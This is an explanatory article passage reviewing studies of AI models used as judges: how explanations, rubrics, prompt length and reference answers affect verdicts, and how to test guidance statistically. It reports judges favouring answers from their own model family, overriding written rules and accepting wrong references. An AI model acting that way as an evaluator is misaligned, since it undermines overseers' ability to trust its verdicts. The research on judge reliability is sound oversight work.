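A model that does not reason by default might still judge better if asked to explain its verdict before giving it. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) tested this in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* with GPT-4o, which scored responses from 1 to 5. Each task came with its own hand-written criteria and a reference answer, and the researchers removed one or both. The table shows the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores.

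| What the prompt contains | Score only | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Criteria only | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Reference answer only | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 |

Writing an explanation made almost no difference when GPT-4o had the criteria. It helped most when the judge had neither criteria nor a reference answer, perhaps because it led the judge to identify what a good response would need. Even then, the correlation rose by only 0.065. Adding the criteria and the reference answer without an explanation raised it by 0.242.

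Llama-3.1-70B, a weaker judge, depended more on this guidance than GPT-4o did. When the researchers removed both the criteria and the reference answer, Llama's correlation fell from 0.641 to 0.346, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.666 to 0.487. Both models date from 2024, and the reference answers may have given Llama subject knowledge that GPT-4o already had.

Longer criteria did not always help. Describing only the lowest and highest scores worked about as well as describing all five, apparently because the judges could infer the scores in between.

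#### Stronger judges without the explanation

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, published in December 2025, introduced a test called SAGE that compares more judges. It has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time, and the pair counts as inconsistent if the judge's preference changes. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so the differences are subtle.

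The researchers had 13 judges explain each verdict before giving it, then repeated the test with a prompt that allowed only the verdict. For some of these judges, the table shows the share of hard pairs on which each was inconsistent.

| Judge | Explanation first | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.6% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.3% | 64.9% |
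| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.2% | 41.7% |

The researchers conclude that weaker judges need the explanation on hard items, while some top models, such as Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3, remain steady or even improve without it. The other results fit this conclusion less well. GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker judges, improved without the explanation, and the small Qwen3-4B hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3 is an odd example of a top judge, because it was the third least consistent of the 13 judges when it gave explanations. The three models that improved by 9% or more on the hard pairs were also the only ones to improve on the easy pairs. Whether explanations help may depend more on how a model was trained than on how strong it is.

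The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 should be interpreted separately because both models reason before they write an answer. A prompt that allows only a verdict removes their explanation but not their reasoning. Their steady results on hard pairs suggest that the explanation was mostly redundant, but don't show how well the models would judge without reasoning. The explanation may have helped a little on easy pairs, where removing it raised inconsistency from 7.2% to 8.2% for Gemini and from 11.5% to 14.2% for DeepSeek-R1.

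A more elaborate procedure, in which copies of a model debated each pair in roles such as critic, psychologist and scientist, did worse than a plain explanation. On easy pairs, the debate raised Qwen3-4B's inconsistency from 12.9% to 33.4%. On hard pairs, it lowered Qwen3-30B's inconsistency from 64.9% to 51.8%, but a plain explanation lowered it further, to 41.3%.

A prompt that makes a judge more consistent may not make it more accurate. In SAGE, having a judge write one rubric per question and reuse it for every pair reduced inconsistency by 16.1%. In tests by Sun and colleagues, rubrics that judges wrote for themselves left average accuracy almost unchanged. Across the 13 judges, the more consistent ones tended to make fewer errors, but this is a comparison between judges and does not show whether using a prompt to make one judge more consistent also improves its accuracy.

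### Ten reasoning models and three lengths of prompt

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested longer prompts on ten models that all reason by default, ranging from Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one task, the judges marked Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The judges were also given the verified correct answer to each question, so they mostly had to check whether two answers matched, which is much easier than solving the question.

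Every judge worked with three prompts. The base prompt had a minimal instruction. The short prompt had more detailed instructions and four examples. The long prompt had principles for deciding what counts as correct, 14 examples and five steps: find the response's final claim, compare it with the correct answer, check the reasoning behind that claim, choose a verdict and output it.

Ten judges at two levels of reasoning effort gave 12,000 verdicts for each prompt. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published error counts.

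| Prompt | Accuracy | Share of errors that were wrongful passes | Wrongful passes | Wrongful failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.6% | 81.3% | 330 | 76 |
| Short | 96.8% | 73.3% | 283 | 103 |
| Long | 96.0% | 52.4% | 249 | 226 |

Accuracy barely changed, but the judges' errors shifted from wrongful passes toward wrongful failures. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measure leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrongful passes. This share fell from 81.3% with the base prompt to 52.4% with the long one, mostly because the long prompt added wrongful failures. It prevented 81 wrongful passes but caused 150 wrongful failures, which is worthwhile only if passing a wrong answer does at least about 1.9 times as much harm as failing a right one. The short prompt prevented 47 wrongful passes and caused only 27 wrongful failures.

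The long prompt reduced accuracy most for two judges. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 98.1% with the base prompt to 93.7%, and GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 97.4% to 93.5%. The number of times DeepSeek failed a correct answer rose from 4 to 54, and for Terra it rose from 9 to 56. Neither judge passed fewer wrong answers. The accuracy of the other eight judges changed by a point or less, and together they made slightly fewer errors with the long prompt (321) than with the base prompt (352).

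This looks a little like expertise reversal. DeepSeek and Terra were among the three most accurate judges with the base prompt, and the five least accurate judges all gained slightly from the long prompt. But accuracy on this task is a poor measure of general capability, since gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, was more accurate than GPT-5.5 with every prompt. Some of the pattern would appear by chance, because a judge that does unusually well with one prompt will tend to do less well with the next, but chance alone can't explain a fall of four points.

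#### Was the prompt longer or the standard stricter?

The long prompt also changed the standard for passing. Its instructions were to check that the reasoning was sound and to fail a response for one critical error, even if the final answer looked plausible. If Gemini reaches the right number through a faulty derivation, a judge with the base prompt could reasonably pass the response, but a judge that follows the long prompt should fail it.

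The study would probably count that failure as an error, because the judges themselves supplied most of the labels. There were 60 combinations of judge, prompt and reasoning effort. When at least 90% of them gave a response the same verdict, that verdict became its label. Only a third of the combinations used the long prompt, so a stricter reading would usually be outvoted. Of the 150 extra wrongful failures, about 125 were on responses that the majority had labelled. DeepSeek and Terra may have applied the new rule more strictly than the other judges. To find out, someone would have to check the derivations in the responses they failed.

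The researchers settled the other 47 responses by hand. On these, accuracy rose from 61.8% with the base prompt to 65.0% with the short one and 66.3% with the long one. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't suggest that more detailed prompts harm judges on hard cases.

The study cannot isolate the effect of the five steps, because the judges received the principles and the extra examples along with them. Giving judges the principles with and without the steps could separate the effects of the two.

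#### Less reasoning and the same accuracy

Lowering the judges' reasoning effort barely changed their average accuracy, which was 96.5% at the default setting and 96.4% at the low one. Leniency hardly changed either. This makes sense when the judge has the correct answer. All 60 combinations agreed on 429 of the 600 responses, so most responses needed little thought to judge. On SAGE's comparisons, where the judge had no correct answer, gpt-oss-120b became more consistent as its reasoning effort increased. An overseer who wants to save money on reasoning should therefore be more careful when there is no answer key.

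The choice of model affected the verdicts more than the prompt did. With every prompt, at least 96% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were passes for answers it should have failed. The long prompt, which told the model to be thorough, reduced these errors only from 74 to 61. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the model may favor the answers because another Gemini model wrote them.

#### Where detail improved the ratings

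The same ten judges also rated about 1,000 sentences for sentiment or toxicity, and the researchers compared their ratings with averages from groups of 10 or 15 people. For sentiment, Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.96 with all three prompts. For toxicity, it rose from 0.910 with the base prompt to 0.916 with the short one and 0.941 with the long one.

Human raters agreed less on toxicity (alpha of 0.68) than on sentiment (0.86), so a judge has more to learn about what these particular raters considered toxic. The longer prompts gave the judge more information about that standard by including examples with human ratings, and the long prompt also described every point on the scale.

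Part of the gain came from correcting for a confusing scale. One of the four scales ran from −3 to 3, and on it the judges rated sentences as too toxic, probably because they read 0 as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. With the base prompt, the average toxicity rating was off by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, and the long prompt reduced this to 0.12. Without the −3 to 3 scale, it was off by 0.14 with the base prompt and 0.11 with the long one. A client could have avoided most of the problem by choosing a different scale.

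Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts. That is reasonable advice for checking answers against a key, where the standard is fairly obvious. But their toxicity results support including more detail when people disagree about the standard and the client has ratings to show the judge.

### The "prompting inversion"

In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) makes the stronger claim that detailed rules help mid-level models but harm advanced ones. Khan calls this the "prompting inversion". The study is about solving grade-school math problems, so it is only indirect evidence about judges. But if strict rules can make a stronger model worse at a task it does well, they might also make it a worse judge.

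Each model received the question alone, with a request to think step by step, or with a set of rules. The rules were to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", show every calculation, use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and not use outside common sense. The table gives the percentage of problems each model got right.

| Model | Problems | Question only | Step by step | Rules |
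|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 86 | 91 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88 | 93 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.00 | 96.36 | 94.00 |

The first half of the inversion, the rules' lead on GPT-4o, could be chance. The rules led by only four problems, 97 to 93, and even if they corrected four answers and spoiled none, a split that one-sided would happen by chance one time in eight. On GPT-5, the rules did worse than the step-by-step request by 31 problems out of 1,317, which is too many to be chance.

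However, GPT-5 made 79 errors both with the rules and with the bare question, so the rules neither helped nor hurt relative to the unguided baseline. They look harmful only when compared with the simpler prompt. Khan found that the benefit of the rules disappeared but did not reverse.

The plain request to think step by step still helped more capable models. It removed 36% of GPT-4o-mini's errors, 42% of GPT-4o's and, on the full set of problems, 39% of GPT-5's. The GPT-5 result would be surprising if the model was already reasoning by default, and it is unclear which model Khan tested. The paper calls it "gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01", but OpenAI released GPT-5 ten months after that date, in August 2025.

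#### What the rules did wrong

Khan reviewed the errors on the 100-problem sample, including one that GPT-5 made when given the rules. The problem says that Ben's iPhone is "two times older" than Suzy's, which is one year old, and that Brandon's is four times older than Ben's. With the step-by-step request, GPT-5 took Ben's phone to be two years old and Brandon's to be eight, which is the intended reading. With the rules, it read "two times older" as one year plus two more and got the wrong answer.

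In another problem, Sarah sells 15 cups of lemonade at $2 each on Monday and 20 cups "at the same price" on Tuesday. With the rules, GPT-5 responded that it was unclear whether the price per cup or the day's total was the same, and refused to answer. In a third, a $40 shirt is 25% off, with another 10% off the sale price. GPT-5 calculated the $30 sale price but stopped there, on the grounds that the problem did not state the second discount in dollars.

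In each case, the model followed a bad rule too closely. The prompt banned common sense, which everyday language depends on. A checklist item can mislead a judge in the same way, as when the rule against inferences led the judge to fail the answer about Oracle's two chief executives. A model that follows instructions less closely might have ignored the ban and got the lemonade problem right. Rules could plausibly harm stronger models more in this way, but only when the rules are wrong. This explanation is also based on only three errors, since Khan did not sort the 79 errors on the full set by cause.

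The evidence that rules helped GPT-4o also has problems. In one of Khan's examples, the model had to continue the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12. It answered 17 with the step-by-step request, which Khan counts as wrong, and 18 with the rules. But 17 is the natural next term, because the gaps between the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The problem's wording does give 18, but that wording doesn't fit the earlier numbers. Other examples are more convincing. In one, a party needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests won't come. Without the rules, GPT-4o allowed for the absent guests twice. With them, it used the stated ratio.

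The scoring may also have favored the rules. A program looked first for the words "Final Answer:", which only the rules required. If it found neither those words nor a boxed answer, it took the last number in the response. Without the rules, a model was therefore more likely to be marked wrong for mentioning another number after the right answer.

### Longer prompts and extra steps in teaching

More recently, *StudentBench* (2026) measured how much people improved on material from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, after lessons from AI tutors. In a pilot, learners improved more on average with minimal prompts than with expanded ones for all three tutors tested (Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5). The number of sessions differed between prompts and tutors, and the researchers treat the comparison as exploratory. The result also may not apply to judges, because a tutor has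 to respond to the learner, which a long list of instructions might make harder, and a judge doesn't.

*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of prescribing a single step. Each model saw a map of points worth different rewards and the route a learner had taken through it. The learner knew only some of the links between points, and the model could reveal one more. To choose well, the model had to infer from the route which useful links the learner did not know. Without help, most models made choices close to those of an ideal teacher.

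In some training rounds, before the models chose a link to reveal, the researchers told them to mark three links that the learner probably didn't know. This step had made human teachers better, and the improvement lasted after the researchers removed it. The models marked sensible links but did not reliably choose better ones to reveal in later rounds. Another version had them mark the links next to the largest rewards, which can distract from what the learner needs. Several models then taught worse, some even during training, right after completing the step.

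Many of the human teachers had been relying on simple rules of thumb, so the first exercise gave them a better method. Most of the models already behaved as if they had that method, so the exercise added little. The models also followed the instructions in both versions, including the unhelpful one. An overseer who sees that a judge completed every prescribed step therefore can't conclude that the steps improved its verdict.

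## How to tell whether guidance improved the judging

Higher agreement among AI judges does not by itself show that a rubric improved their judging, because judges can agree on a wrong verdict. In the cloud-security experiment, for example, Sonnet and Haiku agreed on ten of the twelve incomplete reports under the bare instruction, and they were wrong about all ten. People who test a new rubric often check whether it increases agreement. This check needs no human labels, and disagreement can be a sign that a rubric is unclear.

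### Judges that agree more without getting closer to the experts

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested a way to repair rubrics using only judges' disagreements. Claude Opus 5.5 split each rubric into clauses, and five judges from three companies applied every clause to a sample of work. Opus then rewrote the clauses that the judges disagreed on most. It was given the disputed work and the judges' reasons, but never any human scores.

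Han and Kim added a control to test whether the choice of clauses mattered. Opus followed the same instructions to rewrite the same number of clauses, picked at random from those it had not already rewritten. The full study used 129,770 requests and covered news summaries from the SummEval dataset, medical conversations from HealthBench, and replies in casual chats. The table shows the results for the summaries.

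| Rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Random other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges by 0.069, while rewriting randomly chosen ones left it almost unchanged. So the judges' disagreements had shown which clauses they read differently. But agreement with the experts changed by −0.007 (confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021), so it may have risen or fallen slightly.

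Suppose a clause requires a summary to contain "only important information", and the judges disagree about whether background counts as important. If Opus rules background out, all five judges will apply the same rule. But if the experts had counted background as important, the judges will now agree on the wrong reading. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and using a few human labels or the raters' original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

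On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance. Agreement with physicians on the medical conversations fell by 0.023, which was not significant after correction for the nine planned comparisons, though it would look like a real decline if it were the only one. The test was also weak, because Opus rewrote only five of the 34 medical criteria, and these applied to 15% of the items.

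### Why judges can share a mistake

AI judges are trained on overlapping text and in similar ways, so they may make similar errors. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI judges with three human raters on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two raters' scores.

| What they rated | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
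|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Meeting the task's checkable requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two qualities, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. This gap mostly disappeared for requirements that a rater could check. Agreement among judges is therefore least reliable as evidence of good judging on matters of taste or convention, where judges also most need to be told the standard.

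Adding judges does not solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined 84 wrong but confident verdicts from a specialized model. The median verdict of three ordinary language models was wrong in the same way in 73 of them.

A shared rubric can also produce agreement by itself. Bagaria and colleagues predicted judges' verdicts better than chance from the text of the rubric, without the response the judges were assessing. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score writing by two models. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the average correlation between their scores was about 0.24. The average rose to about 0.62 when all three used the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still wrote their own criteria under them.

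Song and colleagues conclude that the structure of a rubric accounts for 62% of total agreement. The figure seems to be the increase of 0.38 divided by the 0.62 agreement that the judges reached. It does not mean that 62% of the agreement is false, since judges with different rubrics are partly measuring different things and their scores ought to correlate less. The study had no human scores, so it cannot show whether the shared headings made the judges more accurate.

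One of their examples shows why lower agreement can be an improvement. The judges gave more than 9 out of 10 to a pitch for a for-profit school tutoring company in China, and none noticed that China had banned such businesses in 2021. Song and colleagues then had each judge write down what it knew about the subject before writing a rubric. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1's was 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9. The judges now disagreed because two of them had found serious faults in the plan.

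### When the human raters disagree

Comparing judges with people is better than comparing judges with each other, but researchers usually combine several people's ratings into one label. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can make a judge look better than it is. In one dataset, six people rated how well programmers' notes explained the reason for a code change. On the half of the notes with the most disagreement, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63 between GPT-4 and the median human rating, but only 0.40 among the six people.

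GPT-4 had an easier comparison than the people it appears to beat here. It was compared with the median human rating, which smooths out individual raters' quirks, while each person was compared with other individuals. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, agreement rose to 0.57, and the remaining difference from GPT-4 was not statistically significant.

Selecting items because people disagree on them also distorts the comparison with humans. On disputed summaries of code, GPT-4-turbo led the human baseline by 0.43. He and colleagues then put one of the human raters in the judge's place and selected summaries on which the other two raters disagreed. That person also appeared to beat the others, by 0.48 for summaries of Java code and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on those summaries was smaller, at 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python.

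A study of guidance should compare the judge with a person working under the same conditions, and should include undisputed items. This is still necessary for newer judges, because Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored below the matched human baseline in all nine comparisons that covered a full dataset.

### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out whether guidance becomes less useful as judges improve, researchers would need to vary the guidance and the judge separately. They could have several judges from one model family assess the same reports under five conditions. The texts below are invented for the cloud-security case.

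| Condition | What the judge receives besides the task and the report |
|---|---|
| No guidance | Nothing |
| Standard only | "A report must name every serious weakness. It need not recommend a fix." |
| Procedure only | "Read the inventory twice and take notes before you read the report." |
| Both | Both of these texts |
| Irrelevant text | Rules for booking a meeting room |

The procedure must not reveal the standard. Telling the judge to look for each weakness in the report would imply that omissions matter, so any improvement might come from that hint. The irrelevant text shows whether prompt length alone changes the verdicts. It should be as long as the two guidance texts combined, and researchers can pad the shorter prompts with parts of it so that all prompts except the first are the same length.

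The answer format should also stay the same. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of judges that check the work of AI agents, used one format throughout. The researchers varied what the judge saw of an agent's work separately from what they asked the judge to do, and recorded their predictions before the runs.

Judges from the same model family differ less in their training than judges from different companies, but the larger model is not always the better judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 46.3% with the smallest model to 67.8% with the largest on one set of comparisons, but fell from 77.9% to 76.9% on another. Researchers should therefore measure each judge's capability directly by testing it without guidance on similar items.

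These items must be separate from the ones in the main experiment. Otherwise, a judge that happens to do well without guidance will look more capable than it is, and will also seem to gain less from guidance. Luck alone could then make guidance appear to fail with the best judges.

### Reading the interaction

A logistic regression can test whether the effect of guidance changes with capability:

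logit P(correct) = a + b·guidance + c·capability + d·guidance × capability

P(correct) is the probability that a verdict matches the reference label, and its logit is ln(P / (1 − P)), the log of the odds of being right. Guidance is 1 if the judge has it and 0 if not. If the weakest judge has a capability of 0, a describes its accuracy without guidance and b describes how much guidance helps it. The coefficient c describes how capability affects accuracy when judges have no guidance.

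The interaction, d, is how much the effect of guidance changes with each extra unit of capability. If d is positive, guidance improves the odds more for more capable judges. If d is zero, it improves the odds equally for all judges. If d is negative, guidance becomes less useful or more harmful as capability rises.

A negative d is not yet a reversal. For a judge of capability k, the effect of guidance is b + dk, which becomes negative only when k passes −b/d. Suppose guidance raises the weakest judge's accuracy from 60% to 80%, which makes b about 1. The strongest judge has a capability of 3 and scores 90% without guidance. The result for this judge depends on d:

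| d | Strongest judge's accuracy with guidance | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97.8% | 7.8 |
| 0 | 96.1% | 6.1 |
| −0.2 | 93.1% | 3.1 |
| −0.5 | 84.5% | −5.5 |

Only the last row shows a reversal. When d is −0.2, the equation gives a turning point at a capability of 5, well beyond any judge in the experiment. A claim of harm in that case would be a guess about untested judges.

The equation also assumes that the effect changes at a steady rate, which may be wrong if the weakest judges cannot apply the guidance. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), four judges used rubrics to compare writing by experts and by a model. Three preferred the experts' stories and encyclopedia articles, but the weakest, Qwen3.5-27B, preferred the model's. Guidance might do little for a judge like that, help a better one a lot, and help the best one less. A single value of d would not show this pattern, so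 researchers should also report the gain for each judge.

Some items are hard for every judge, and a regression can account for this with a term for each item. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations, used such a regression and included an interaction between judge and condition. Individual judges may also react to a prompt for reasons unrelated to capability. The model in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* allows for this with a separate adjustment for each judge in each condition. A study with only two judges can't separate these individual reactions from an effect of capability, no matter how many items the judges grade.

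### How many items the test needs

Detecting an interaction takes far more data than detecting a simple effect. Consider two judges, each with and without guidance, which gives four cells. Suppose accuracy is around 80% in every cell, and each cell uses different items. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4 percentage points with a 5% significance test. The number of items per cell is

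n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × m × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.04²

where m is the number of cells in the comparison. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the 80% chance of detection, and 0.8 × 0.2 is the variance of a single right-or-wrong verdict.

The simple effect of guidance on one judge compares two cells, with and without guidance, and needs about 1,570 items per cell, or about 3,100 verdicts in total. The interaction is the difference between two judges' gains from guidance. It includes the random error from four cells, so it needs about 3,100 items per cell, or about 12,500 verdicts in total.

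Even this many items may be too few. If guidance adds 4 points for the weaker judge and 2 for the stronger one, the gains differ by only 2 points, and detecting that interaction takes about 12,500 items per cell.

#### Using the same items in every cell

Researchers can reduce these numbers by using the same items in every cell. If a report is hard for both judges, with or without guidance, its difficulty largely cancels out when one result is subtracted from another. Let ρ be the correlation between any two cells in whether the verdict on each item is right. If ρ is the same for every pair of cells, the number of items required per cell falls from n to n(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, measuring the interaction takes about 1,570 items per cell instead of 3,100. The same labels serve all four cells, so people label about 1,570 items in total instead of 12,500.

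The savings are similar in practice. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) analyzed 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard and found that using shared items cut the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns about a common mistake with sample-size calculators. An experiment needs 1,028 shared items to tell 65% accuracy from 60% with a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, but multiplying the result by (1 − ρ) gives only 515 with three of the five formulas and tools Kotawala checked.

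Related items provide less information than the same number of independent items. Miller (2024) reports in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, the true standard error was about three times the figure calculated by treating the questions as independent. A judge's verdicts on ten criteria for the same report are related in the same way. Repeating each verdict can reduce random variation, but it does not replace a wider range of items.

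These formulas also give the smallest interaction that an experiment can reliably detect. With 170 items, about as many as Peng and colleagues used to test a strict instruction on coding transcripts, that is roughly 17 points with separate items, or 12 with shared items and a correlation of 0.5. In the apparent reversal they found, the effects on the two weakest judges differed from the effect on the strongest by about 18 and 21 points. Those differences are large enough to take seriously, but the experiment could easily have missed a reversal half that size.

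### What can look like a reversal

A ceiling on accuracy can shrink a better judge's gain even when d is zero, but other problems can produce an apparent loss.

#### Labels from raters who are weaker than the judge

If a judge is right and the label is wrong, the study counts the verdict as an error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pass/fail labels are wrong. Without guidance, a strong judge gets 855 of the 900 correctly labelled items right, along with 50 of the mislabelled ones. With guidance, it gets 873 and 80 right:

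| | True accuracy | Accuracy measured against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| With guidance | 95.3% | 89.3% |

The study would report slight harm even though the guidance removed half of the judge's errors. A weaker judge that shares the raters' mistakes would not face this penalty, so the guidance would seem to help weak judges and hurt strong ones.

Researchers can ask better-qualified people to recheck the labels that judges dispute. In one comparison in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), two judges, GPT-6 and JEV, disagreed on 69 items. The labels favored GPT-6 on 60 items and JEV on nine. A person who rechecked them agreed with 56 of the labels that favored GPT-6, but with only one that favored JEV. Most of the other rechecks were inconclusive. The labels had therefore, if anything, slightly understated GPT-6's lead. People should also recheck some labels that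 the judges accept, because a mistake shared by judges and raters would otherwise go unnoticed.

Rechecking a label helps when it is about a matter of fact. If the label records what a client wants, only the client can correct it, and a judge that disagrees with the label is wrong for that client, however capable the judge is.

#### A rubric tuned on one model

Researchers often revise a rubric until a particular judge does well with it. If that judge is small, the rubric may contain many warnings about mistakes that a larger judge does not make. The larger judge may then gain less because nobody adapted the rubric to it.

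*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge of AI-generated images and changed only the model that wrote the rubric. The judge scored 75.9% with no rubric, 77.5% with one from the small Qwen3-VL-8B, 78.3% with one from GPT-5 and 79.2% with its own. The higher scores could come from rubrics that suited the judge better or from rubrics that were better overall, since Qwen is also the weakest of the three models that wrote them.

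A rubric tuned with one model can also help others. Sun and colleagues learned their criteria with GPT-OSS-120B, then tried them on four other judges. All five did better with these criteria than without a rubric, and average accuracy rose from 57.4% to 80.6%. But Huynh and colleagues found that the same edited rubrics raised GPT-4o's agreement with human raters on some essay traits and lowered Llama's. A fair test would use guidance written before anyone had seen a judge's results, or tune the guidance equally for every judge on separate items.

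#### Answers that the software cannot read

A program usually extracts the verdict from a judge's answer, and it can fail if the answer is incomplete or in the wrong format. How these failures are counted can change the results a great deal. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two specialized judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 32.2% and 48.7% when unreadable answers counted as errors. On readable answers alone, they scored 57.5% and 67.0%, so the gap between them shrank from 16.5 points to 9.5.

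Stronger judges can have this problem too. In a trial run by Han and Kim, a limit on answer length cut off nine of 90 outputs from Opus, the largest model on the panel, because its reasoning used up the space. If a long rubric makes a capable judge reason for longer, the same limit could make the rubric look harmful.

Leaving out unreadable answers can also mislead, because the remaining items may be easier. Yang and colleagues compared judges only on items where both gave a readable answer. Researchers should also report the failure rate for each cell and show how the results change when failures count as errors.

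Even a readable verdict can contradict the judge's reasoning. Under one medical criterion in Han and Kim's study, a response fails if it asks the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response broke this rule, then marked the criterion as met. The program recorded a pass, and only someone who read the explanation would have known that Haiku had interpreted the rubric correctly.

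## What human overseers still have to supply as judges grow stronger

People guide judges for several reasons, and not all of them concern accuracy. In the payroll case, an overseer might add an instruction for any of these four:

| Reason | Example | What the instruction supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The judge lacks skill | "List the weaknesses in the inventory before you read the report." | A method the judge would not use by itself |
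| The judge lacks the standard | "A report need not recommend a fix." | A decision the client has made |
| The client does not trust the judge's preferences | "Do not pass a report for being well written." | A limit on the judge's own taste |
| Other people must be able to check the verdict | "Quote the sentence that reports each weakness." | A record to compare with the report |

Greater capability reduces only a judge's need for help with method. The judge still has to be told what the client decided, and greater skill does not make it share the client's preferences or open its verdicts to inspection. There is a serious objection to each part of this argument.

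### What capability can replace

A list of steps helps a judge only if it would otherwise skip a useful one. Capable judges can skip steps even when they know them. In Zhang's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 made far fewer errors on incomplete answers when the prompt had it look for each claim in the reference. The need for such prompts may not be permanent, because developers can train a judge to make these checks by default without knowing anything about a particular client.

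Training can also bring out skill that a model fails to show. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.443 out of 1 when it wrote a yes or no for each criterion. A simple classifier that used the same model's internal activations scored 0.835. It was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, so it also learned how GPT-4o applies the criteria.

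Human overseers still have to supply the standard the judge should apply. Suppose 100 companies would send a judge the same inventory and the same report, and 70 of them accept reports without remedies. A judge that knows only the task can do no better than follow the majority, so it will be right for at most 70 companies. Greater capability can help it reach 70 but not exceed it.

The best objection is that a real judge will often have more information than the task provides. Given a client's old reports and complaints, a strong judge might work out whether remedies matter, which would raise the ceiling. This is a good argument against writing everything down, but a weaker one against needing people, because the old reports contain people's decisions. The objection also fails when the client faces a new kind of work and has not decided anything yet.

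*Aligning Autoresearch* gives an idea of how specific human direction has to be. The researchers had an AI agent build hard but fair tests of research skill for other agents. Claude Opus 5, which took no part in building them, scored 98.0 on the test the agent designed without direction. On a test about replies to peer reviewers, it scored 83.1 when a person had described the goal in one sentence, and 65.9 when a person had written a detailed specification and chosen the source material. The chosen sources may explain some of that difference, and the researchers expect the pattern to change as models improve. Building a test is a different job from judging, but both depend on what someone considers worth measuring.

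Human overseers still have to decide whether to trust a judge. It may favor confident prose or work from its own model family, and these preferences may persist as it becomes more skilled. It can also ignore a written rule against them.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told 13 judges to mark answers against a reference answer, then replaced the references with wrong ones. A judge that followed instructions would accept any answer that matched the new reference, however odd the answer was. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about the same as guessing. More detailed instructions did not solve the problem. Accuracy hardly fell when the replacement matched what the judge already believed, so the judges could follow the procedure when it did not conflict with their beliefs.

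Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity does not fix this, and their results for larger models in the same family support that conclusion. But GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost 13.8 points on the science questions, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. Newer judges may therefore be much better at following references that contradict their own answers. Still, it is easier for a judge to accept a wrong answer to a science question than to give up a preference that influences every verdict.

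A rule can help people notice when a judge breaks it, but it cannot make the judge trustworthy. If the client has written that remedies are optional and the judge fails a report for lacking one, anyone can see the mistake. Without the rule, people might mistake the same verdict for high standards.

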